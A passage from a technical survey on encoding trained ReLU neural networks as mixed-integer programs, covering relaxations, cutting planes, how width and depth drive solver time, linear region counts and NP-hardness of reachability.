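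The sum $x_1 + x_2$ equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the big-M relaxation allows the same outputs at both points. Any linear relaxation must allow an output of 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. But a tight relaxation must be exact at (1, 0), because that point is a corner of the square and isn't between any other allowed inputs.

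The gap between the relaxation and the true output can be arbitrarily large. In another example from the same paper, a neuron sums an even number of inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0, but with 100 inputs the big-M relaxation allows an output as high as 50.

### The tightest description of one neuron

Anderson and colleagues found a complete set of inequalities for a neuron with any number of inputs. Let $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ be the smallest and largest values that the term $w_i x_i$ can take, and let $b$ be the bias. Each subset $I$ of the inputs gives one inequality:

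$$h \le \sum_{i \in I} \left( w_i x_i - \ell_i (1 - a) \right) + \Big( b + \sum_{i \notin I} u_i \Big) a$$

If $a = 1$, the right-hand side is the pre-activation with the terms outside $I$ raised to their largest values, so it is at least $z$. If $a = 0$, it is a sum of nonnegative differences $w_i x_i - \ell_i$, so it is at least $z = 0$. The inequality is therefore valid in both states.

For the two-input neuron, the four subsets give $h \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5a$, $h \le 0.5a$, $h \le x_1 - 0.5a$ and $h \le x_2 - 0.5a$. The big-M encoding contains only the first two. Adding $h \le 0.5a$ to each of the last two cancels $a$ and gives $h \le 0.5x_1$ and $h \le 0.5x_2$.

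With these inequalities, the formulation is ideal, meaning that $a$ is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, so the relaxation alone would give the exact answer for a single neuron over a box of inputs.

A neuron with 50 inputs has $2^{50}$ subsets of inputs, about $10^{15}$, and none of the corresponding inequalities is redundant. But a solver needs only the few that its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one without checking them all. For each input, it takes the smaller of $w_i x_i - \ell_i(1-a)$ and $u_i a$. The sum of these terms, plus $ba$, is the tightest limit on $h$. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of inputs. At the relaxed solution $(1, 0)$ with $h = 0.25$ and $a = 0.5$, the smaller terms are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the bias contributes −0.75. The limit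 is therefore −0.25, which is below the current $h$, so the solver adds the corresponding inequality, $h \le x_2 - 0.5a$, and solves the relaxation again.

Inequalities that a solver adds in this way are called cutting planes, or cuts. They remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Solvers also generate their own cuts, which work for any mixed-integer program.

The older route to an ideal formulation splits the inputs into two copies, $x = x^{\text{on}} + x^{\text{off}}$, with

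$$h = w \cdot x^{\text{on}} + ba \ge 0, \qquad w \cdot x^{\text{off}} + b(1-a) \le 0$$

The formulation multiplies the bounds on each input by $a$ for $x^{\text{on}}$ and by $1-a$ for $x^{\text{off}}$. In effect, $x$ must be a weighted average of one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. This extended formulation has few constraints per neuron, but each neuron needs its own copy of the whole previous layer. For the oil field's riser networks, with four inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, big-M needs 104 continuous variables for the inputs and neuron outputs, and the extended formulation needs 2,804.

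### Tests of the ideal formulations

Anderson and colleagues tested the formulations on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 676 ReLUs in a convolutional layer and 16 in a later one. Each of 100 problems was to find how far a wrong digit's score could rise above the right one's when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on one thread for up to 30 minutes per problem. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme runs.

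| Formulation | Average time (s) | Average gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M without any cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.03% |
| Extended | 890 | 1.26% |
| Big-M with cuts from the ideal formulation | 174 | 0.53% |

Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems, and the extended formulation on 19. But big-M was faster on a second network of the same shape, trained with a penalty on large weights, averaging 435 seconds against 1,120 for the extended formulation. Cuts from the ideal formulation brought the average down to 9 seconds.

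Results on a larger network were less encouraging. In a shorter version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues measured only the bound that the solver reached before any splitting, which has to fall below zero for verification to succeed. Big-M alone gave an average bound of 302 in 3 seconds, and adding the new cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts reached 247 but took 613 seconds. On every problem, the solver failed to finish even the first linear program of the extended formulation within 30 minutes. The new cuts thus achieved most of the improvement from Gurobi's cuts in far less time, but about 85% of the distance from the big-M bound to zero remained.

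### Formulations between big-M and the ideal one

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay et al., 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into $N$ groups, adds up the weighted inputs within each group, and applies the extended formulation to the $N$ group sums instead of the separate inputs. This requires only $N$ extra variables per neuron. One group gives the same relaxation as big-M, one group per input gives the ideal formulation, and splitting a group always tightens the relaxation. Of the inequalities above, the formulation includes only those whose subset $I$ consists of whole groups, so two groups add two inequalities to big-M's.

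The method works better when weights of similar size are grouped together. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If each group has one small and one large weight, the large terms dominate both sums, and the constraints give almost no information about the inputs with small weights. Putting the two small weights in one group and the two large ones in the other constrains the inputs more evenly. The method therefore sorts the weights and cuts the sorted list into groups with equal numbers of weights. It solved fewer problems with random groups, and once all formulations had tightened bounds, big-M outperformed the versions with badly chosen groups.

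The experiments used Gurobi 9.1 with a one-hour limit, on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows selected results as the number of problems solved.

| Problem | Network | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging change to a digit, total change up to 5 | 2 layers of 100 | 38 | 59 | 48 |
| Most damaging change to a photograph, total change up to 5 | 2 layers of 100 | 62 | 69 | 85 |
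| Proof of robustness for a photograph, each pixel changing by up to 0.01 | larger convolutional | 40 | 72 | 35 |
| Smallest change that alters a digit's label | 2 layers of 50 | 52 | 93 | 89 |

Across all the tests, the new formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M and were on average 2.2 times as fast on those solved. Using two groups was better than big-M in nearly every test, but using four was sometimes worse, as in the robustness proofs on photographs. In the photograph test with 100 neurons per layer, the number of solved problems began to fall at about seven groups. Extra variables make every case slower to solve, and at some point the tighter bounds no longer eliminate enough cases to make up for the slowdown.

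These times come from old versions of Gurobi, and the ratios may differ in newer ones. But Huchette and colleagues also report that the extended formulation often performs worse than its tight relaxation would suggest, as do Vidal and Ferry (2026) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. The standard encoding is still hard for newer solvers. In *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026), a study of power systems, Gurobi's own machine-learning package failed to solve 8 of 10 price scenarios within the time limit when the network was 400 neurons wide.

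### Why the example's bound stays at 1.5

None of these formulations improves the bound on the example network. Each of its neurons has a single input, so the only subsets $I$ are the empty set and the set containing that input, which give the two big-M limits. Big-M is therefore already ideal for each neuron, but the relaxed maximum is 1.5 instead of 1.

The remaining error comes from relaxing the neurons separately. The relaxed output $h_1 = 1.5$ at $x = 1$ is the average of the first neuron's outputs at $x = -1$ and $x = 3$, which are 0 and 3. The second neuron outputs 0 and 4 at those inputs, so a relaxation that averaged both neurons over the same two inputs would have $h_2 = 2$ and give $y = 1.5 - 2 = -0.5$. The solver instead combines $h_1 = 1.5$ with $h_2 = 0$, a pair that no mixture of inputs averaging to $x = 1$ can produce.

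An inequality that contains both neurons can rule it out:

$$h_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{h_2}{4}$$

This inequality holds for every input from −1 to 3, with equality from 1 to 3. At $x = 1$ with $h_2 = 0$ it limits $h_1$ to 1, and adding it to the relaxation lowers the maximum of $y$ to exactly 1 without splitting. A constraint on the 0-1 variables alone would not be enough. For example, $a_2 \le a_1$ is valid here because the second neuron can be on only if the first one is, but the solution with $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0$ satisfies it.

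Researchers call this limit the single-neuron or convex relaxation barrier, after *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which derives the best convex relaxation of a single activation function. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) gets past the original barrier by accounting for all of a neuron's inputs, as the ideal formulation does, and verifies significantly more networks with modestly more computation. But this doesn't help when each neuron has only one input, and in larger networks the relaxation still allows different neurons to use different mixtures.

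Choosing a different network for the same function can't always avoid the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. The obvious network is $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows the neuron to output 0.5 at (1, 1), so the relaxed maximum is 1.5 although the true maximum is 1.

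### Relaxing several neurons together

The convex hull of the whole network's graph would remove the weakness completely, but computing it generally requires combining one piece for each activation pattern that occurs. Even within one layer, the joint hull of $n$ neurons combines up to $2^n$ pieces, and *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) calls computing it practically infeasible. The k-ReLU method described there instead divides a layer into groups of $k$ neurons and computes a joint relaxation for each group. With $k = 3$, a group has at most eight combinations of states. The method ignores dependence between groups, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes cases where k-ReLU is no tighter than the triangle relaxation.

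Cuts can also link neurons, including neurons in different layers. One method runs a mixed-integer solver on the network only to collect its cuts, then uses them in a faster GPU program that computes bounds. On large networks, the solver may not return any cuts in time. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) therefore takes cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. If the search shows that no counterexample has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the inequality $a_1 \le a_2$ excludes this combination from the rest of the search.

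Semidefinite programs, which optimize over matrices instead of lists of numbers, can include products of neuron outputs. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) discusses an inequality for every pair of neurons:

$$(h_j - h_i)\left( (h_j - h_i) - (z_j - z_i) \right) \le 0$$

The inequality holds because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers and never reverses their order. The relaxed solution of the example network violates it because the outputs differ by 1.5 and the pre-activations by only 1, which makes the left-hand side 0.75. Adding the inequality to the two triangle relaxations would lower the bound from 1.5 to about 1.29, which is only part of the full correction.

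Semidefinite relaxations generally scale poorly, however. According to Vidal and Ferry, semidefinite and mixed-integer formulations both reach their limits at a few thousand ReLUs. The leading verification tools instead combine fast, looser bounds with branching on neuron states, and some add cuts. One recent hybrid also uses semidefinite bounds in this process and handles networks with tens of thousands of neurons. These tools are built to analyze a network on its own, whereas the networks in a planning problem like the oil field's share variables with routing decisions and other constraints. Linear cuts are the easiest of these methods to reuse there, because a mixed-integer solver accepts them directly.

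## How do width and depth drive the solving time?

The size of the mixed-integer program for a ReLU network grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the solving time grows much faster. A larger network has more unstable neurons, each with a 0-1 variable to branch on. It can also have more linear regions, so its inputs can produce more activation patterns. Its big-M constants tend to be larger too, which loosens the relaxation. Width and depth affect each of these differently.

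### Solving times of small networks

Tsay trained networks with two inputs and 25 neurons per hidden layer on three standard test functions, then used Gurobi to minimize each network's output. Himmelblau's function has four equally deep minima, the peaks function has several hills and valleys, and Ackley's function is a bowl covered with ripples. Gurobi ran on eight processor cores with a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

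The table gives averages for networks trained without any penalty meant to make them easier to solve. Nodes are the subproblems the solver examines in branch and bound, and the relaxation gap is the distance between the bound from the first LP relaxation and the network's true minimum.

| Function | Hidden layers | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau | 2 | 50 | 23.93 | 18,530 | 4.08 |
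| Himmelblau | 3 | 75 | 53.91 | 841,316 | 243.87 |
| Himmelblau | 5 | 125 | 350.81 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 |
| Peaks | 2 | 50 | 13.39 | 10,547 | 2.37 |
| Peaks | 3 | 74.9 | 32.07 | 462,620 | 117.38 |
| Peaks | 5 | 124.9 | 232.06 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 |
| Ackley | 2 | 50 | 17.84 | 14,683 | 3.82 |
| Ackley | 3 | 75 | 94.92 | 1,642,697 | 462.94 |
| Ackley | 5 | 125 | 777.85 | over 2.5 million | over 1,800 |

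Almost every neuron was unstable, so a third layer added 25 binary variables. That multiplies the number of possible activation patterns by $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. The number of nodes rose much less, by a factor of 44 to 112, because the solver's bounds ruled out most patterns without checking them. But if the number of nodes for Himmelblau's function kept growing by a factor of 44 per layer, a five-layer network would need about 1.7 billion of them. At the speed the solver reached on the five-layer networks, that would take about two weeks.

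Plate and colleagues had used the same three functions in a broader study. They trained 1,080 networks, one for each combination of the three functions, one to ten hidden layers, 25 or 50 neurons per layer, three activation functions (the ReLU and two clipped versions) and six strengths of a penalty on large weights, including zero. They then minimized each network's output using Gurobi with a 300-second time limit.

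Without the penalty, Gurobi could not solve any network with 50 neurons per layer and more than four hidden layers. For Ackley's function, it already failed at three. Narrower networks gave similar results. Four layers of 50 neurons make a network of only 200 neurons, which is tiny by machine-learning standards. Gurobi finished 151 of the 360 runs on networks trained without the penalty, including the clipped ones.

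### How the constants grow with depth

The cheapest way to get a neuron's big-M constants $L$ and $U$ is interval arithmetic, which passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron has weights $w_i$ and its $i$-th input can vary over a range of width $r_i$. A positive weight multiplies the input's highest value in $U$ and its lowest in $L$, and a negative weight does the reverse. Either way, the input adds $|w_i| r_i$ to the distance between the two bounds, and the bias cancels:

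$$U - L = \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

An unstable neuron outputs values from 0 to $U$, so its upper bound becomes $r_i$ for the next layer, which multiplies it by more weights. Tsay describes the widths as compounding multiplicatively through the layers. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to well over 1, as they usually do when there are dozens of them, the constants grow exponentially with depth. Extra width raises the growth factor per layer by adding terms to each sum, and extra depth applies that factor again.

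An example from Huchette and colleagues, which they use to count linear regions, also shows how wrong these bounds can be. One layer of four neurons computes

$$F(x) = \max(0, 4x) - \max(0, 8x - 2) + \max(0, 6.5x - 3.25) - \max(0, 12.5x - 11.25)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $F$ rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises to 1 again and falls to 0, so its graph has four linear pieces. A second layer with the same four neurons can compute $F(F(x))$. Each of the four pieces of $F$ covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second layer makes the full zigzag on each, giving 16 pieces. With $L$ layers there are $4^L$ pieces.

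The output never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, however many layers there are. Interval arithmetic gives the following bounds on it instead:

| Layers | Linear regions | True range of the output | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 1 | −7.25 to 7.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 to 1 | −135.4 to 72.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 0 to 1 | −1,480.7 to 761.9 |

The upper bound of 7.25 after one layer comes from setting the first and third neurons to their highest values, 4 and 3.25, and the other two to zero. But the first neuron reaches 4 only at $x = 1$, where the second outputs 6. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, and each later layer starts from the previous layer's exaggerated range. The upper bound grows about tenfold per layer.

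Such constants add unnecessary binary variables and loosen the relaxation. The first neuron of the third layer has a pre-activation between 0 and 4, so it is never off and needs no binary variable. Interval arithmetic gives it bounds of −541.5 and 291.5, so it is treated as unstable and given one. With these bounds, the triangle relaxation lets it output up to 189 when its pre-activation is zero.

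The zigzag network has hand-picked weights, but the pattern is also common in trained networks. Plate and colleagues found an exponential increase in the constants of a trained network with ten hidden layers, and call this typical of interval arithmetic. The relaxation gaps in Tsay's table also fit this explanation. They grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.3 when the third hidden layer was added, and by a further factor of 6.5 to 8.2 with the next two.

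### Counting linear regions

With the pattern fixed, optimizing over a network is a linear program, so the number of patterns that some input produces is a natural measure of difficulty. For one hidden layer, the largest possible number has an exact formula. With two inputs, each neuron adds one dividing line. A new line drawn across $m$ others crosses each of them at most once, so they cut it into at most $m + 1$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. With 25 neurons the total is at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 25) = 326$. For $n$ neurons and $n_0$ inputs, it is

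$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{i}$$

which is close to $n^{n_0}/n_0!$ when $n$ is much larger than $n_0$. As long as there are no more neurons than inputs, all $2^n$ patterns can occur.

In a deeper network, the second layer can cut each region of the first into at most 326 pieces again, and the third layer can do the same to each of those. This gives a limit that multiplies from layer to layer. For $L$ hidden layers of width $W$, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the number of patterns is at most

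$$O(W^{L n_0})$$

for any choice of weights. The depth is in the exponent and the width is in the base, so the bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Some networks do have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth, as the zigzag shows, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts the result that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with as many parameters.

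Serra and Ramalingam (2018) point out in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* that the known formulas for bounding the number of linear regions give the same result for all networks of the same dimensions, whatever their weights, so we learn little from them about a particular network. The bound also assumes that each layer cuts every region as finely as possible, which often can't happen. For example, where only one neuron in a layer is on, the layer's output varies along a line, and two neurons in the next layer can cut that line into at most three pieces, not four. Huchette and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect.

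How many regions does an ordinary network have? Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights, under mild conditions, the average number in a unit volume of input space is at most

$$\frac{(T N)^{n_0}}{n_0!}$$

where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $T$ is a constant that depends on how steep the network is and how its biases are spread. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also argue that over the whole input space the average is about $N^{n_0}/n_0!$, the same as for a single layer with all the neurons in it.

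They argue that one neuron creates many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times as the input moves. This requires the pre-activation to swing widely or the weights and bias to be coordinated, as in the zigzag. Random weights rarely meet either condition, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning to. To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the input space. The count started near $N^2/2$, as predicted for a plane, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It also stayed near its starting value when the networks had to memorize random data, where more regions should help.

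For networks of Tsay's dimensions, these formulas differ enormously:

| Hidden layers of 25 | All patterns, $2^N$ | Upper bound $W^{L n_0}$, constant ignored | Typical number, $N^{n_0}/n_0!$ | Nodes for Himmelblau's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 390,625 | about 1,250 | 18,530 |
| 3 | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{8}$ | about 2,800 | 841,316 |
| 5 | $4.3 \times 10^{37}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | about 7,800 | over 2.3 million |

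If the typical numbers are roughly right for these trained networks, the solver examined far more nodes than there are regions. This can happen because a node fixes only some of the neurons. The solver can set a neuron in the third layer to on and one in the second to off even if no input produces that combination, and it discards the node only if the relaxation has no solution or a bound that is bad enough. With loose constants, the relaxation often has a solution, so the solver keeps splitting cases that contain no input.

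With two inputs, one could list all the regions, as Plate and colleagues did to count them. Starting from one region, they computed the formula for each neuron's pre-activation there. Each formula gives a line in the input plane where that neuron would switch, and the innermost lines form the region's edges. Crossing an edge switches one neuron and leads to the neighbouring region, and repeating these steps in each new region reaches all of them. A linear function on a polygon is lowest at a corner, so the network's minimum is at a corner of one of the listed regions.

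The method does not scale to many inputs, because the typical number has the input dimension in its exponent. For 100 neurons it is about 5,000 with two inputs, 4 million with four, and $3 \times 10^{13}$ with ten.

The region count is only loosely related to solving time. Among the networks of Plate and colleagues, those trained on Ackley's function had the most regions and were the hardest to minimize. But a very light penalty on the weights cut the solving time to 0.21 of its former value and the distance between the bounds to 0.13, while the average number of regions stayed almost unchanged, at 1.09 times the original. In Tsay's results for a version of Ackley's function with five inputs, networks with five layers of 25 neurons took 1,541 seconds on average. That was no longer than their two-input counterparts, which ran out of time, even though the formula gives about 250 million regions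 for the five-input networks and 7,800 for the two-input ones.

### The depth paradox

A deep network can often fit a function as well as a shallow one that has more parameters. In most modelling, a smaller model of the same accuracy is preferable, and Grimstad and Andersson expected the same to hold in optimization. On their oil field, it didn't. They had fitted the wells and risers with two sets of networks, one shallow and one deep, with the same number of neurons in each pair:

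| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Well networks | 2 layers of 20 | 4 layers of 10 |
| Weights and biases | 481 | 361 |
| Average error | 0.73% | 0.48% |
| Riser networks | 2 layers of 50 | 5 layers of 20 |
| Weights and biases | 2,851 | 1,801 |
| Average error | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| Binary variables in the whole problem | 536 | 536 |
| Constraints in the whole problem | 1,416 | 1,338 |
| Result after one hour, interval bounds | plan found, gap 7.5% | no plan found |

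The deep version has fewer parameters and constraints than the shallow one and fits about as well. But after an hour, the solver had found no feasible solution for the deep version, while for the shallow one it had found a solution but not yet proved it optimal.

Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of the typical number of regions depends only on the number of neurons, so it gives about 4 million for both the shallow and the deep riser networks, which have 100 neurons and four inputs. If this estimate holds here, the two versions have similar numbers of binary variables and regions, and something else must explain the difference in solving time. The bound $W^{L n_0}$ does differ, at about $4 \times 10^{13}$ for the shallow networks and $10^{26}$ for the deep ones. Raghu and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of neurons, this bound keeps rising with depth until the layers are only about three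 neurons wide.

The constants are the most likely cause. With interval arithmetic, the average distance between a neuron's bounds was about 2.6 times as large per layer in the deep riser networks as in the shallow ones. Once Grimstad and Andersson had computed the tightest possible bounds, the solver needed only 5 seconds for the deep version and 20 for the shallow one, which supports this explanation. Computing those bounds took almost three hours for the deep networks and ten minutes for the shallow ones, so in this case depth made good bounds slow to compute rather than making the search itself hard. Grimstad and Andersson suggest a different explanation, that a deeper network links more variables together through its chain of layers. The two explanations are compatible, since errors in the bounds also build up along that chain. The comparison rests on a single oil field.

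Tsay's networks for the five-input Ackley function allow another comparison, although the numbers of neurons don't match exactly:

| Hidden layers | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 25 | 125 | 376.81 | 2,851,019 | 1,541 |
| 3 of 50 | 149.6 | 32.70 | 2,044,480 | 1,364 |
| 5 of 50 | 249.9 | 1,955.61 | over 468,135 | over 1,800 |

The five-layer network in the first row has 25 fewer binary variables than the three-layer one, but its relaxation gap is more than eleven times as large and it took slightly longer to solve. Both average times are close to the 1,800-second limit and probably include runs stopped at that limit, so the true difference in time could be larger or smaller.

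The effects of width and depth are easier to distinguish in the gaps. Doubling the width of the five-layer network raised the gap about fivefold. Adding two layers to the network of width 50 raised it sixtyfold, even though this added fewer neurons. Width also slows the solver, because it makes every linear program bigger. The wider five-layer network has about four times as many weights as the narrower one, and the solver processed about 260 branch-and-bound nodes per second instead of 1,850.

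### Why the number of neurons predicts so little

People usually measure the size of an embedded network by its number of neurons, which tracks the solving time within one family of networks but not across families. Optimizing over a network with three layers of 25 neurons took 117 seconds when the network had learned the peaks function and 463 seconds when it had learned Ackley's, with practically the same number of unstable neurons. The number of neurons also doesn't show how many of them are stable, how they are divided into layers, or how large the weights are.

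Counting only unstable neurons removes the first of these problems but not the others. When Tsay trained three-layer networks on Himmelblau's function to have tight relaxations, all 75 neurons stayed unstable, but the solving time fell from 244 seconds to about one.

A small relaxation gap doesn't guarantee a fast solve either. Five-layer networks trained in the same way had an average gap of only 0.01, but the solver still needed 693,029 nodes and 582 seconds, because the gap measures only the first relaxation and the solver had 125 neurons left to branch on.

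## Is the difficulty unavoidable in theory?

The solving times in the previous section come from one solver on particular networks, so a better algorithm might be faster. But an algorithm that is fast on every ReLU network is very unlikely to exist, because it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems where decades of work have found none. The proofs of this hardness use networks with many inputs or many layers. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, a simple method finds the exact maximum in polynomial time.

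### The problem, stated precisely

The maximization problem is to find the largest output of a network with given weights and biases over the box defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input. The reachability problem is to decide whether any input to such a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the input and the output.

Complexity theory works with yes-or-no questions, so the maximization problem becomes "does some input in the box give an output of at least $t$?" This is a reachability problem with the constraint $y \ge t$. A fast method for answering it would also find the maximum to any accuracy, by binary search on $t$.

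Given the activation pattern of a suitable input, solving one linear program confirms that such an input exists. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Integer programming is NP-hard, but this alone doesn't make the problem hard for ReLU networks, because the integer programs that encode them might be an easy special case.

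### A reduction from 3-SAT

Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verification tool Reluplex that optimizing over a ReLU network is NP-hard in general. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", as in "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$". The reduction turns any such formula into a network whose maximum determines whether the formula can be true.

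*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) does this with a single hidden layer. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max\big(0, \tfrac12 - x_i\big) + \max\big(0, x_i - \tfrac12\big) \Big] - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\big(0, 1 - s_j(x)\big)$$

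Here $s_j$ is the sum of the three entries of clause $j$, counting a variable as $x_i$ and a negated variable as $1 - x_i$. The two neurons in the square brackets add up to the distance between $x_i$ and ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1.

For the clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", the sum is $p + (1 - q) + r$, so the last neuron computes $\max(0, q - p - r)$. If this is the only clause, the network has three inputs and gives these outputs:

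| $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Clause | Clause neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | true | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | – | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the network needs the first sum. Setting every input to ½ keeps every clause neuron at zero for any formula, but the first sum then contributes nothing.

The output can therefore equal $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The maximum is $n/2$ if the formula is satisfiable and lower otherwise. A polynomial-time method for maximizing ReLU networks would thus solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time. The network needs only 600 hidden neurons for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

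The LP relaxation cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. For each input, the triangle relaxation allows the two neurons in brackets to output $(1 - x_i)/2$ and $x_i/2$, which add up to ½. With every input at ½, the relaxed output is $n/2$ for every formula.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability stays NP-hard when each ReLU has at most one input with a nonzero weight. The big-M encoding is already ideal for such neurons, so the problem remains hard even when each individual neuron is encoded ideally.

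### Counting regions when the inputs are few

The network in the reduction has as many inputs as the formula has variables. When a network has only a few inputs, we can list its linear regions and solve one linear program in each.

The previous section counted the regions for one hidden layer with two inputs by adding one neuron at a time. The same argument works with $d$ inputs, except that each boundary has $d - 1$ dimensions instead of being a line. If $R(n, d)$ is the largest number of regions that $n$ neurons can create, the last neuron adds at most $R(n-1, d-1)$ of them, so

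$$R(n, d) = R(n-1, d) + R(n-1, d-1), \qquad R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1$$

This recurrence is Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients. Its solution is the sum in the previous section, which grows like $n^d$ for fixed $d$.

| Neurons in one hidden layer | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 21,700 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 79,375,496 | $7.1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ |

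A network with 1,000 neurons and two inputs has about half as many regions as one with 20 neurons and 20 inputs can have. Checking all of the first network's regions at a thousand linear programs a second would take about eight minutes. The list of regions therefore stays short if either the number of inputs or the number of neurons is small.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to deeper networks, where each layer splits the regions left by the layers before it. Their algorithm lists the pieces, discards those with no interior, and stores the inequalities and the affine formula for each of the others. After the last hidden layer, it maximizes each region's formula over the allowed inputs and keeps the best result. With $K$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons, the running time is

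$$n^{Kd} \cdot \text{poly}(N)$$

where $N$ is the number of bits needed to write down the problem and $\text{poly}(N)$ is some polynomial in $N$. If $K$ and $d$ are fixed, this is polynomial.

Limiting the number of inputs does not remove the hardness if the depth can grow. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input, if there is no limit on the number of layers. The zigzag network in the previous section also has only one input, and its number of linear pieces multiplies with every layer.

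A polynomial running time can still be too long. For an oil-field riser's neural network, with four inputs and two layers of 50 neurons, the upper bound is 251,176 pieces per layer, or about 63 billion regions in total. The typical number is closer to 4 million, but the oil field has two such networks, and combining their regions gives about 16 trillion cases, before counting the eight wells. The polynomial guarantee also applies to listing regions, not to branch and bound, which in the previous section's examples examined far more cases than there were regions.

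### Must the exponent grow with the number of inputs?

If a network has $u$ unstable neurons, we can optimize over it by solving one linear program for each of the $2^u$ combinations of their states. The running time is exponential only in $u$ and grows with the size of the rest of the network as a polynomial of fixed degree. A problem that can be solved in time $f(k) \cdot \text{poly}(N)$, for a parameter $k$ and input size $N$, is called fixed-parameter tractable, and FPT is the class of such problems.

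Listing regions scales less well, because the running time grows with the width raised to the power of the number of inputs. With ten inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the number of regions by about a thousand. A running time such as $2^d \cdot \text{poly}(N)$ would be much better. Some questions about ReLU networks have algorithms of this kind. For example, checking whether a network with one hidden layer always gives different outputs for different inputs is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

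Froese and colleagues show that such a method is unlikely to exist for maximization, even with one hidden layer. They start from a graph problem called Multicolored Clique. Every vertex of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the question is whether the graph contains $k$ vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. The network has one input per colour, and choosing a vertex means setting the input for its colour to the vertex's label.

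The labels are whole numbers chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the inputs for two colours are labels that add up to 9, the vertices must be those labelled 1 and 8. The network can therefore recognize an edge from a single weighted sum. It adds 1 to its output for each colour whose input is a valid label and for each pair of colours whose inputs add up to the sum of an edge's two labels. Its maximum is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the required vertices exist, and at most $k + k(k-1)/2 - 1$ if they don't.

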